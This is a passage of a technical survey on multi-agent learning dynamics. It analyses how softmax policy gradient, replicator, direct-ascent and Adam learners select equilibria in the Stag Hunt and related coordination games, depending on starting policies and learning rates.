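The derivative of x with respect to θ is x(1 − x), and it enters the calculation twice. Player 1's gradient with respect to its own probability is 3y − 2, so by the chain rule its gradient with respect to its logit is

dθ₁/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2).

A change in the logit then changes the probability at a rate that depends on x(1 − x) again:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · dθ₁/dt = x²(1 − x)²(3y − 2).

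With softmax logits, f(x) = x²(1 − x)², the square of the replicator's factor, x(1 − x). At an even mix, f is 1/16, compared with 1/4 for the replicator. At x = 0.99, it is about 1/10,000, compared with about 1/100.

The first factor comes from sampling. A REINFORCE agent adds its reward times 1 − x to the logit after hunting stag, and subtracts its reward times x after hunting hare. The average change in the logit is therefore x(1 − x) · 5y − (1 − x)x · (2 + 2y), or x(1 − x)(3y − 2). An agent that hunts stag 99% of the time hunts hare about once in a hundred rounds, and each stag hunt moves the logit only slightly. The second factor comes from the softmax curve, which is so flat at its ends that even a large change in the logit barely changes the probability.

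Many implementations give each player two logits, one per action. Only the difference between them affects the policy, and because one rises as fast as the other falls, the difference changes twice as fast as a single logit would. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives this version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a leading factor of 2, and then adds a noise term. The factor changes the time scale but not the paths or basins.

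*On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for any number of actions, softmax policy gradient in one game is the replicator dynamics in another. In the second game, each action's payoff is its advantage over the player's average payoff, multiplied by the probability of playing it. In the Stag Hunt, the new payoffs are x(1 − x)(3y − 2) for stag and the negative of that for hare. These payoffs depend on the player's own policy, so no ordinary payoff table produces them, and known results about the replicator dynamics do not automatically carry over.

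Policy gradient changes the logits by the same expression by which the replicator changes the probabilities, as Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*. The two rules still differ, because the softmax that converts logits to probabilities introduces the second factor.

Natural policy gradient removes one factor of x(1 − x) by dividing the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the agent's choices depend on the parameter. For a single logit, the derivative of the log-probability is 1 − x after stag and −x after hare, and the Fisher information is the variance of this derivative, x(1 − x). Dividing leaves dθ₁/dt = 3y − 2, and the probability follows the replicator. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, give the same update in discrete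 steps, which multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of the learning rate times the action's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Bernasconi and colleagues also mention NeuRD, a modified softmax policy gradient whose average motion is the replicator's. So two agents with identical softmax policies can follow different flows, depending on which gradient they use.

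### The softmax separatrix

Since f is positive strictly between 0 and 1, the softmax flow climbs the same potential as before to the same two corners, and it has the same saddle at (2/3, 2/3). Near the saddle, deviations grow or shrink at a rate of 3f(2/3) = 4/27. A pair of learners that starts 0.001 from the saddle along the diagonal needs about 3,100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 to move 0.1 away, more than four times as many as under the replicator.

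To find the boundary, integrate H′(x) = (x − 2/3)/(x²(1 − x)²). Two partial fractions do the work:

1/(x(1 − x)²) = 1/x + 1/(1 − x) + 1/(1 − x)²,

1/(x²(1 − x)²) = 1/x² + 1/(1 − x)² + 2/x + 2/(1 − x).

Take the first minus two thirds of the second, integrate, and multiply by 3 to clear the fractions. The result is

G(x) = 1/(1 − x) + 2/x − ln(x/(1 − x)).

As with the other rules, the separatrix is the set of points (x, y) where x and y lie on opposite sides of 2/3 and G(x) = G(y). If one player starts above 2/3 and the other below, they reach stag when the player above has the larger G.

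This equation has no simple solution for y but is easy to solve numerically. At x = 0.8, G is 5 + 2.5 − ln 4 = 6.114, and the matching y is 0.486. At x = 0.9, G is 10.025 and the matching y is 0.262. For each rule, the table gives the smallest y from which the pair still reaches stag.

| Player 1's start, x | Direct ascent | Replicator | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
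| 0.90 | 0.433 | 0.354 | 0.262 |
| 0.95 | 0.383 | 0.244 | 0.124 |
| 0.99 | 0.343 | 0.105 | 0.022 |

When the players start at x = 0.9, y = 0.3, player 1's advantage for stag is −1.1 and player 2's is +0.7. Player 1's advantage is larger in magnitude, and player 1 is also nearer the threshold. Under direct ascent and under the replicator, player 1 crosses first and the pair ends at hare. Softmax multiplies player 1's advantage by 0.0081 and player 2's by 0.0441, giving initial speeds of 0.009 and 0.031. Player 2 therefore crosses first, and the pair ends at stag.

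When starting policies are spread evenly over the square, numerical integration of the boundary gives stag a basin share of 29.8% under softmax, compared with 22.2% under direct ascent and 26.4% under the replicator. Each player then earns 2.89 on average, slightly more than under the other two rules.

Simulations give figures of about this size. Besides their 27.0% for ordinary policy gradient, Shcherbinin and colleagues, whose agents also learn through a logit, report 29.8% in a sweep over the strength of their modified update, with the modification off, and 31.25% over 80 seeded runs of 2,000 steps. These figures only weakly confirm the calculation, because the 95% interval they give for an estimate of 27% from 100 runs is 19.3% to 36.4%, which includes the calculated shares of all three rules. The comparison also makes sense only for a game with the same threshold.

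The threshold decides whether softmax helps. For a general p*, the conserved quantity comes from

(1 − p*)/(1 − x) + p*/x + (1 − 2p*) ln(x/(1 − x)),

and numerical integration gives these stag shares:

| Threshold p* | Direct ascent | Replicator | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 68.0% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| 1/2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3/5 | 32.0% | 35.5% | 37.7% |
| 2/3 | 22.2% | 26.4% | 29.8% |
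| 3/4 | 12.5% | 16.1% | 20.4% |

Softmax moves the basin shares towards one half, enlarging the stag basin when stag is the risky choice and shrinking it when stag is the safe one. At these thresholds, it never gives the risk-dominant equilibrium the smaller basin.

### The less committed player gives way

The reason is easier to see in logits. Substituting x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) into G turns the separatrix into

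e^θ₁ + 2e^(−θ₁) − θ₁ = e^θ₂ + 2e^(−θ₂) − θ₂.

Suppose θ₁ is large, so player 1 nearly always hunts stag, and θ₂ is very negative, so player 2 nearly always hunts hare. Player 1's advantage for stag is then close to −2, and x(1 − x) is close to e^(−θ₁). θ₁ therefore falls at a rate of about 2e^(−θ₁), so e^θ₁ falls at a roughly constant rate of 2. Player 2's advantage for stag is close to +1, and by the same calculation e^(−θ₂) falls at a roughly constant rate of 1.

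Each player therefore has a quantity to run down before it changes its mind. Player 1 needs a time of about e^θ₁/2 and player 2 about e^(−θ₂). These are equal when e^θ₁ = 2e^(−θ₂), or

θ₁ + θ₂ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

and the boundary approaches this line as the disagreement grows. (At the saddle, where both logits are ln 2, the sum is 1.39.) The time needed is exponential in the size of the logit, so a small lead in commitment outweighs a large difference in incentive. Player 1 has twice as much to gain by switching, and a logit just 0.69 further from zero than player 2's makes up for it. With equal commitment, player 1 gives way and both end at hare.

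Commitment matters much less under the other two rules. Under the replicator, θ₁ falls at the rate 2 and θ₂ rises at the rate 1, so the boundary approaches θ₁ = −2θ₂, and the stag hunter needs a logit twice as large in magnitude as the hare hunter's. Under direct ascent, the boundary meets the edge of the square at y = 1/3, a logit of −0.69. If player 2 starts below that, no amount of commitment by player 1 will lead player 2 to hunt stag.

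A stag hunter with a logit of 10 has a 0.005% chance of hunting hare. It can win over a partner whose starting chance of hunting stag is as low as a third under direct ascent, about 0.7% under the replicator, and about 0.009% under softmax. The same holds in reverse for a committed hare hunter. The offset is ln 2 in this game and ln(p*/(1 − p*)), the logit of the threshold, for a general threshold p*.

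### Where softmax sits among related rules

In the q-replicator family that Sakos and colleagues compare, which contains direct ascent (q = 0) and the replicator (q = 1), a larger q slows a player more near certainty. The value q = 2 gives what they call log-barrier dynamics, whose two-action factor is

x²(1 − x)² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

The numerator of the q = 2 rule is the softmax factor, and the denominator is 1/2 at an even mix and 1 at the ends. Softmax is therefore close to the q = 2 rule but does not belong to the same family. The ratio of its speed to that of the q = 2 rule is half as large at an even mix as it is near certainty.

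They find a conserved quantity for every q. Up to a constant multiple, the one for q = 2 in the Stag Hunt is

1/(1 − x) + 2/x + 3 ln(x(1 − x)),

which differs from the softmax G only in its logarithm. The terms that dominate near the corners are the same, so the two boundaries enter the corners along the same line. Integrating numerically gives the q = 2 rule a stag share of about 31%, slightly more than softmax.

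Taking q to infinity shows how much commitment alone can enlarge the basin of stag, the payoff-dominant equilibrium. A player's speed then depends entirely on how near its probability comes to 0 or 1 on the way to the threshold. With a threshold of 2/3, if player 1 starts at x above 2/3 and player 2 starts at y below 2/3, the pair reaches stag whenever y > 1 − x. Stag's basin covers 4/9 of the square in total. For any threshold p* of at least one half, stag's share in this limit is 2p*(1 − p*), which is at most a half. For p* below one half, where stag is risk-dominant, its share is 1 − 2p*(1 − p*), which is more than a half. So the risk-dominant equilibrium keeps the larger basin even in this limit, and stag's share goes to zero as p* goes to one.

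Sakos and colleagues also prove that, in almost all potential games and for every q, the dynamics converge to a Nash equilibrium from any start with all probabilities positive. This result covers a much broader class than two-action games, but it does not determine which equilibrium the dynamics reach. Their guarantee on the average payoff holds only for q = 0. In symmetric two-action potential games where the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant, the average price of anarchy under direct ascent is at most 2, however bad the worst equilibrium is. This guarantee does not cover the Stag Hunt, where the payoff-dominant equilibrium is not risk-dominant.

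### Slowness near deterministic policies

The exponential waiting time also applies to a single learner whose partner never changes. Suppose the partner always hunts hare and the learner starts with a stag logit of 10. The logit falls at the rate 2x(1 − x), and 1/(x(1 − x)) equals e^θ + 2 + e^(−θ), so the time to get down to an even mix is

½ ∫ (e^θ + 2 + e^(−θ)) dθ from 0 to 10 = (e¹⁰ − e^(−10) + 20)/2 ≈ 11,000.

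Under replicator dynamics, the logit falls at a constant rate of 2, so it takes 5 time units to fall by 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, this takes 500 updates, compared with 1.1 million for policy gradient on softmax logits.

Two learners who favor different actions can stay miscoordinated for a long time. Suppose player 1 starts at θ₁ = 10 and player 2 at θ₂ = −9. Under the replicator, player 1 switches after about 5 time units and both go to hare. Under softmax, the logits sum to 1, which is above 0.69, so both go to stag, but only after about 8,100 time units. Until then, player 1 earns almost nothing and player 2 earns almost 4. A training run of 100,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 covers 1,000 time units. It would show steady rewards and logit gradients below 0.0002 for both players, so the pair might well appear to have converged. They would still be far from an equilibrium,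 since player 1 could gain 2 by switching to hare.

The starting points that softmax adds to the stag basin lie mostly towards the two corners where the players choose different actions. Learning is also slowest there, so finite runs measure something slightly different from a basin.

Softmax and the replicator differ less in how long they take to leave a near-deterministic policy when learning itself produced that policy. Under both rules, the logit's speed is a function of the logit times the current advantage, so with a fixed partner in each phase, the time needed to undo some learning depends only on how long that learning lasted and on the two advantages. Under either rule, a learner that spends 1,000 time units facing a hare hunter, with an advantage of −2, needs 2,000 units facing a stag hunter, with an advantage of +1, to return to its starting policy, although softmax ends the first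 phase with a logit of about −7.6 and the replicator with one of −2,000. Direct ascent stops at a probability of zero however long the first phase lasts, so it gets back to an even mix in half a time unit. The large gap between 11,000 and 5 applies to agents that begin with extreme logits, for example because of earlier training on something else or a wide random initialisation.

### Three or more actions

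With two actions, a softmax learner facing a fixed partner always moves towards the better action, however slowly. With three or more, it may first move towards a worse one. The logit of action k changes at the rate x_k(u_k − ū), where x_k is the probability of playing the action, u_k is its payoff and ū is the learner's average payoff. The logit of an action that the learner plays often can therefore rise faster than that of a better action it rarely plays.

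Suppose the Stag Hunt has a third action, staying at home, which pays 0. If the partner always hunts stag, stag pays 5 and hare pays 4. A learner that hunts stag with probability 0.02, hunts hare with probability 0.68 and stays at home with probability 0.30 has an average payoff of 2.82. Stag pays 2.18 more than this average and hare 1.18 more, but the policy gradient weights each difference by the action's probability. The learner plays hare 34 times as often as stag, so hare's logit rises at a rate of 0.80 and stag's at 0.04. At first, the probability of hare grows by about 51% per unit of time and the probability of stag falls by about 25%, even though stag is the best reply. Under the replicator dynamics, the probability of stag would grow fastest of the three in percentage terms.

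Bernasconi and colleagues describe exactly when this happens. Let d_k be the amount by which action k pays less than the best reply, and let D be the average of these shortfalls under the learner's current policy. Write b for the probability of the best reply. The ratio of x_k to b rises if and only if

(x_k − b)D > x_k d_k.

A worse action gains on the best reply only if the learner already plays it more often than the best reply and its payoff is above the learner's average payoff. This requires a third action with a still lower payoff to pull the average down. In the example, the left side is 1.44 and the right side is 0.68.

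They call a start a bad initialisation if some worse action gains in this way. If the learner mixes the other actions in fixed proportions and only the probability of the best reply varies, then either every start is good or the starts below some cut-off probability are bad. With hare and home in the proportion 68 to 30, the cut-off is a stag probability of about 22.5%. The uniform policy is never a bad start, because it gives no action a higher probability than the best reply.

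Against a fixed opponent, a bad start only delays the learner. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the learner's expected payoff rises throughout, that it never returns to the bad set after leaving, and that it converges to the best reply, with the remaining loss shrinking at least as fast as a constant divided by time. The detour can matter more when the partner is also learning. While the first player is moving from home to hare, a partner who began by hunting stag finds that hare pays better and starts to move towards it too. By the time the first player would have turned towards stag, the reason for doing so may be gone.

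They also show that the bad set depends on the opponent. In a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium mixes all actions, for any policy except the uniform one, the opponent can use a linear programme to find a strategy that makes that policy a bad start. A partner in a coordination game has no reason to do this, but its ordinary learning also changes the payoffs the learner faces, so a start that was good against the partner's first policy may be bad against a later one.

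### What the convergence proofs say about the start

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, study softmax learners in Markov potential games, which extend potential games to several states. The difficulty with softmax, which direct ascent does not share, is that the gradient is zero at every deterministic policy pair, even one that is not an equilibrium, because x(1 − x) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the gradient is zero when one player always hunts stag and the other always hunts hare, though this pair is not an equilibrium.

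With either ordinary or natural gradients, the learners provably end at a Nash equilibrium if the step size is small enough, every state always has a positive probability of being visited, and the stationary policies are isolated. The Stag Hunt meets these conditions, since its only stationary policies are the four corners and the mixed equilibrium. The theorem rules out the two corners where the players choose different actions, but it does not determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

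Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that the logits converge. Read literally, this assumption fails in the Stag Hunt, where the logits grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of time, as the policies approach either pure equilibrium. They justify the assumption by saying that the action values must converge, but the action values converge whenever the policies do.

The speed of convergence depends on the starting policies through a constant c, the smallest probability that a player gives to its current best reply during the run. Zhang and colleagues bound the average squared Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by switching alone. After T updates the bound is proportional to 1/(c²T) for ordinary gradients and 1/(cT) for natural ones. The bound depends on c because a small gradient does not imply a small gap. In the Stag Hunt, if y is below the threshold,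 player 1's gap is x(2 − 3y) and its logit gradient has size x(1 − x)(2 − 3y). The gap is therefore the size of the gradient divided by 1 − x, the probability of hare, which is the best reply there.

These upper bounds are loose in the Stag Hunt. For the learner with a logit of 10 facing a hare hunter, c = 0.000045 and the waiting time is 1/(2c), or about 11,000, while the bound grows with 1/c². The replicator's waiting time of 5 grows only with the logarithm of 1/c, while its bound grows with 1/c. The waiting times still depend on the start. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025), which extends the analysis to games that react to the policies in use, has the same 1/c factor in its bound for natural gradients and warns that a bad initialisation can make c arbitrarily small.

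A uniform start does not remove the problem when both players learn. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the uniform policy is always a good start against a fixed opponent. Zhang and colleagues started both players from it in a game with identical rewards, where one player has three actions and the other has two. Natural gradient play still got stuck between about iterations 100 and 400, with the gradient and c both close to zero and the Nash gap well above zero. Ordinary gradient play got stuck similarly, later in its run. Zhang and colleagues also cite a result that, with many states, c can be exponentially small in the number of states even from a uniform start.

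Their remedy is a log-barrier penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the logarithms of all the action probabilities to each player's objective. With a single logit, this adds λ(1 − 2x) to the gradient, which pulls the policy towards the even mix and does not vanish when the policy is nearly deterministic. With λ = 0.003, the value in their experiment, the learner with a logit of 10 needs about 1,200 time units to turn instead of 11,000. The penalised learners start from the uniform policy, and their bounds no longer contain c or require isolated stationary policies.

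The penalty biases where the learners settle. In the Stag Hunt with λ = 0.003, players at the hare equilibrium would still hunt stag about 0.15% of the time, and players at the stag equilibrium would still hunt hare about 0.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose this penalty over the more common entropy bonus because their proof requires its stronger push against very small probabilities. They do not claim that it works better in practice.

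## Starting policies, learning rates and optimisers

All the basin shares so far are for starting policies spread evenly over the unit square. Panageas and Piliouras use this convention to avoid assuming anything about the agents' initial beliefs, and note that any other distribution could be used instead. Real learning agents rarely start this way, and their learning rates and optimisers can also differ from those in the plain flows.

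### The distribution of starting policies

A softmax agent starts with a logit, so the natural thing to vary is the spread of the starting logits. If the starting probability of stag is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that its logit is below t is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is the standard logistic distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.81. Drawing the probability uniformly therefore gives fairly large starting logits, and one agent in five begins with a probability of stag below 0.1 or above 0.9.

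Experiments on small games often use this convention. Shcherbinin and colleagues use a 21 × 21 grid evenly spaced in probability. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) also draws initial strategies uniformly, for 10,000 runs of a Stag Hunt. A player in that game gets 1 if both hunt stag, 0.8 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, 0.5 if both hunt hare and 0.1 for hunting stag alone. The advantage of stag is therefore 0.6y − 0.4, a fifth of the advantage in the running example, so plain gradient learners would follow the same paths five times more slowly.

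Neural-network agents usually start much closer to an even mix, because common implementations shrink the last layer's weights, which makes the initial logits small. Suppose each player draws its logit independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In logits, the mixed equilibrium is at (ln 2, ln 2), which is √2 ln 2 ≈ 0.98 from the origin. For all three learning rules, this is the closest point of the separatrix to the origin. With σ = 0.1, the separatrix is nearly ten standard deviations away, so practically every run ends at hare.

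For larger σ, the stag share is the probability that both logits exceed ln 2, plus twice the probability that player 1 starts above ln 2 and player 2 starts below it but above the separatrix. Integrating numerically gives these shares. (For direct ascent and the replicator, the logit only sets the starting probability.)

| Starting logits | Direct ascent | Replicator | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
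| Normal, σ → 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, σ = 0.5 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Normal, σ = 1 | 13.8% | 15.5% | 17.2% |
| Logistic (uniform policies) | 22.2% | 26.4% | 29.8% |
| Normal, σ = 2 | 24.1% | 28.8% | 33.0% |
| Normal, σ = 5 | 27.6% | 37.1% | 44.2% |
| Normal, σ → ∞ | 25.0% | 39.8% | 50.0% |

The starting distribution matters more than the learning rule here. Replacing direct ascent with softmax adds 7.6 percentage points to the share of runs that reach stag when starting policies are uniformly distributed, while changing σ from 0.5 to 2 adds 30 points under softmax. At small σ the rules hardly differ, because the few runs that reach stag start near the mixed equilibrium, where the three rules' basin boundaries have the same tangent.

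When σ is very large, nearly every player starts almost certain of one action, and a quarter of the pairs start with both players favouring stag. The outcome for the half that start in disagreement depends on the learning rule. Direct ascent sends all of these pairs to hare, so the share reaching stag tends to 25%. Under the replicator, such a pair reaches stag if the stag hunter's logit is more than twice the magnitude of the hare hunter's. The boundary approaches two rays from the origin with slopes −1/2 and −2, and the stag region between them spans 143.1 degrees, or 39.8% of the circle. Under softmax, the boundary approaches the line θ₁ + θ₂ = ln 2. The offset of ln 2 becomes negligible as σ grows, so the share tends to one half.

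Under direct ascent, the share of runs that reach the stag equilibrium peaks near 27.6% when σ is about 5. This is above its limit for large σ because a committed stag hunter can still win over a partner whose logit is as low as −0.69. Such undecided partners become rarer as σ grows, so the share falls back towards the limit.

Published experiments differ in where they fall on this scale. Chen and colleagues draw the initial policy parameters in their coordination game from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one parameter per action, the difference between a player's two parameters has standard deviation √2, and softmax learners in the Stag Hunt would then reach stag from 25.8% of starts. Zhang and colleagues started their natural gradient players from exactly even mixes, and the players got stuck on the way to an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, even mixes would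 always lead to hare.

Starting policies with a small spread around an even mix favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, which can also be the better one. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) uses a game that pays each agent 12 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If their choices differ, the agent that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. The advantage of A is 8y − 2, where y is the partner's probability of choosing A, so A is the better choice when y is above 1/4. Against an even mix, A has an expected payoff of 6 and B of 4, and noiseless learners that start with small logits always reach the better equilibrium. If starting policies were drawn uniformly, the share of runs that reach it would fall to 87.5% under direct ascent and 79.6% under softmax. The paper uses the game to show how unlucky samples can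 still lead agents to B.

When two equal learners play Battle of the Sexes, the basins are equal, so the random start alone decides which player gets their preferred equilibrium. Agents from separate runs may therefore have learned incompatible conventions. If paired for one-shot play, they would match half the time and each earn 0.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for partners from the same run.

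*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues) reports a loss of similar size in a repeated version of the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The researchers ran LOLA, a policy gradient method in which each learner anticipates the other's next update, 40 times. Partners from the same run earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, and partners from different runs earned 1.30 and 0.70.

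### When one learner is faster

Scaling both learners' rates by the same factor changes the speed of the gradient flow but not its paths. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* for direct gradient ascent with clipping at the edges, so only the ratio of the rates affects the outcome. Shcherbinin and colleagues found a matching result in simulation. As a control, they raised the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient to match the larger steps of a modified update, and the cooperative share was 27.2%, against 27.0% before.

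*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents sometimes keep their old policy (inertia) and share a learning rate for estimating action values. For every learning rate and every degree of inertia strictly between 0 and 1, the cooperative equilibrium's basin share is between 1/16 and 3/4. When the players are patient enough and explore little enough, a learning rate below 1 can give cooperation a strictly larger basin than a learning rate of 1.

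Now let the two players in the Stag Hunt have learning rates η₁ and η₂:

dx/dt = η₁f(x)(3y − 2),  dy/dt = η₂f(y)(3x − 2).

By the same argument as for equal rates, η₂H(x) − η₁H(y) is now constant. Setting this to zero and dividing by η₁η₂ gives the separatrix, H(x)/η₁ = H(y)/η₂. When the players start on opposite sides of the threshold, the one with the smaller ratio of H to learning rate crosses it first.

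Under direct ascent the separatrix is still a straight line through (2/3, 2/3), but its slope is now −k, where k = √(η₂/η₁). Suppose player 1 is the faster learner, so k is below 1. The stag basin's area is (1 + k)²/(18k) when k is at least 1/2 and 1/3 − k/6 when it is smaller. In Battle of the Sexes, where player 1 prefers A, the line passes through (2/3, 1/3) and A's basin has area 2/3 − k/6. With uniform starting policies, the shares are:

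| How many times faster player 1 learns | Stag Hunt: both hunt stag | Battle of the Sexes: player 1 gets its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 54.9% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 28.1% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 65.0% |
| No limit | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The last row holds for every speed factor f because, in this limit, the outcome depends only on where the slow player started. In the Stag Hunt, both players hunt stag if the slow player's starting probability of stag was above 2/3. For a general threshold p*, the stag share in this limit is 1 − p*, compared with 2(1 − p*)² for players with equal learning rates under direct ascent when p* is at least 1/2. Unequal rates therefore increase the stag share only when stag is the risky choice. In Battle of the Sexes, the fast player prefers A unless the slow player's starting probability of A was below 1/3.

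In Battle of the Sexes, the faster learner has a much larger advantage when both players start near an even mix. With equal learning rates, the even mix lies exactly on the separatrix, and any difference in rates moves the separatrix off that point. Under direct ascent, when the starting logits have a standard deviation of 0.05, a player with twice the other's learning rate reaches its preferred equilibrium in about 99.9% of runs, compared with 54.9% when starting policies are drawn uniformly.

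Softmax learners can offset a difference in learning rates with a small difference in commitment. When player 1 starts almost certain to hunt stag and player 2 almost certain to hunt hare, the Stag Hunt separatrix approaches

θ₁ + θ₂ = ln 2 + ln(η₁/η₂).

A stag hunter that learns ten times as fast as its partner needs a logit only 2.3 higher than its partner's to keep playing stag for as long. Under replicator dynamics, its logit would have to be ten times as large as its partner's.

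The slow player may also have the advantage. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, simulated two players who each choose a point on a circle and want to be near their own favourite spot but far from each other. This game has two stable equilibria. When the players learned at equal rates, two starting points led to the same equilibrium. They no longer did when one player learned at 0.171 and the other at 0.017, although the equilibria did not change. The faster player typically went to its best reply and waited there while the slower one moved. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that the slower player is in effect a leader and has the advantage. In a second simulation, four vehicles crossed a circle while avoiding each other, and which vehicle learned slowly determined the equilibrium they reached.

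Biologists found a similar effect in the evolution of mutualism, in which two species benefit each other. *The Red King Effect* reports that the slowly evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. A book chapter with the same main title explains that slow evolution limits how a species can respond, which lets it commit to threats.

These results are compatible with the two thirds in Battle of the Sexes. The fast learner moves to its best reply to the slow learner's starting policy, so speed helps when that reply is usually the action the fast learner prefers. Suppose instead that two players each demand or concede. If only one demands, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both concede, each gets 2, and if both demand, each loses 3. Conceding is better whenever the partner demands with probability above 1/5. When starting policies are drawn uniformly,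 a much faster learner therefore concedes to the slow one in 80% of runs. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, likewise found that rewards or an asymmetry in payoffs can switch the advantage between the faster and the slower species.

In any of these games, if one player learns slowly and starts committed to its preferred action, both players end at that action. In Battle of the Sexes, if player 2 learns much more slowly than player 1 and starts with a probability of A below 1/3, both always end at B, which player 2 prefers.

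Someone who deploys a learning agent might therefore choose its learning rate strategically. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues analyse this choice for two firms whose pricing algorithms play a Prisoner's Dilemma and always end at the low price. In their example, two firms with high prices earn 8 each, two with low prices lose 1 each, and a firm that undercuts the other earns 9 while its rival loses 3. A firm gains more from charging the low price when its rival also charges it, so a firm that cuts its price quickly makes its rival follow sooner. If both start with a 90% chance of the high price and one firm's learning rate is 1, the other does best with a rate of about 0.91. When both firms choose their rates, both settle on about 0.48. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues say that in ongoing work on coordination games, unequal rates can determine which equilibrium the learners reach. In Battle of the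 Sexes, the calculation above suggests that designers would want fast learners when agents start near an even mix and slow ones when agents start committed to one action.

### Adam and other optimisers

Few practitioners use plain gradient ascent. The most common alternative, Adam, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient is steady and free of noise, this ratio is 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. A simple model of Adam therefore moves each logit at a constant speed in the direction of its gradient:

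dθ₁/dt = sign(3y − 2),  dθ₂/dt = sign(3x − 2).

If player 1 starts above the threshold and player 2 below it, θ₁ falls and θ₂ rises at the same speed, so their sum stays constant until one of them reaches ln 2. The player closer to ln 2 gets there first, and the separatrix is

θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 ln 2.

In probabilities, this is y = 4(1 − x)/(4 − 3x). Substituting u = 4 − 3x turns the area under the curve into (4/9)∫(1 − 1/u)du from u = 1 to u = 4, which is (4/9)(3 − ln 4). With uniform policies, stag's share is therefore

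1 − (4/9)(3 − ln 4) ≈ 28.3%,

between the replicator's 26.4% and softmax policy gradient's 29.8%. For normally distributed logits, θ₁ + θ₂ has standard deviation √2·σ, so the share is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √2 ln 2/σ. This gives 2.5% at σ = 0.5, 16.3% at σ = 1 and 42.2% at σ = 5, and in the limit one half.

The model leaves out how much each player gains by switching, so only the distance to the threshold matters. When the players start at x = 0.9 and y = 0.3, their logits sum to 1.35, just below 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, and the pair ends at hare. Ordinary policy gradient on the same logits ends at stag.

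Adam also removes the long delays that occur when policies are nearly deterministic. With a learning rate of 0.01, a learner with a stag logit of 10 and a partner that always hunts hare needs 1,000 updates to reach an even mix, compared with 1.1 million for ordinary policy gradient. Under ordinary policy gradient, the pair with logits of 10 and −9 stays miscoordinated for 8,100 time units before reaching stag. Under this model of Adam, the pair goes to hare instead, and player 1 crosses the threshold after about 930 updates.

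The model works best with large batches. If an agent updates after every round, most of the squared gradient is sampling noise. For an agent that uses its raw reward, the mean gradient is x(1 − x)(3y − 2) and the mean squared gradient is x(1 − x)[25y(1 − x) + x(4 + 12y)]. If Adam's running averages are close to these means, the logit moves at a speed proportional to

√(x(1 − x)) · (3y − 2) / √(25y(1 − x) + x(4 + 12y)).

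Adam then removes only about half of the slowdown near certainty, because its update has a factor of √(x(1 − x)) where plain policy gradient has x(1 − x). The waiting time is still exponential in the logit, but with half the exponent. Batch size can therefore change which equilibrium Adam reaches, even when noise never pushes a run across a boundary.

Peysakhovich and Lerer used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 to train softmax agents from random initial policies on a Stag Hunt that pays 2 for hunting together and 1 for playing safe. They varied g, the payoff for hunting alone, and found that it affects how often pairs learn to hunt together. Under the sign model, the effect should have the same direction. The threshold's logit is ln(1 − g), so at g = 0 half the runs should reach the joint hunt for any symmetric starting distribution. At g = −1 the threshold is 2/3, and the share should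 be anywhere from near 0 to one half, depending on the scale of the initial logits. The results are therefore hard to interpret without that scale.

Adam's behaviour in other kinds of game may not carry over to coordination games. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) finds that a smaller momentum parameter lets Adam converge over a wider range of step sizes in zero-sum games, while a larger one allows larger steps when Adam minimises a single function. Independent learners in the Stag Hunt climb a shared potential, so the minimisation result is probably more relevant to them.

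An optimiser can change the outcome much more than Adam does. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) transforms the plain gradient with a metric, a matrix that depends on the current policies and is fitted to favour a chosen equilibrium. In its Stag Hunt, each hunter chooses a level of commitment, where 1 is pure stag and 0 is pure hare. Plain gradient play reached stag from 36 of 81 starting points and hare from the other 45, while the fitted metric reached stag from all 81. The metric leaves both equilibria in place but makes hare unstable. Positive learning rates could not make hare unstable in the two-action Stag Hunt, because both players' gradients point towards hare when both probabilities of stag are small.

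## Entropy bonuses and exploration: when a basin shrinks or disappears

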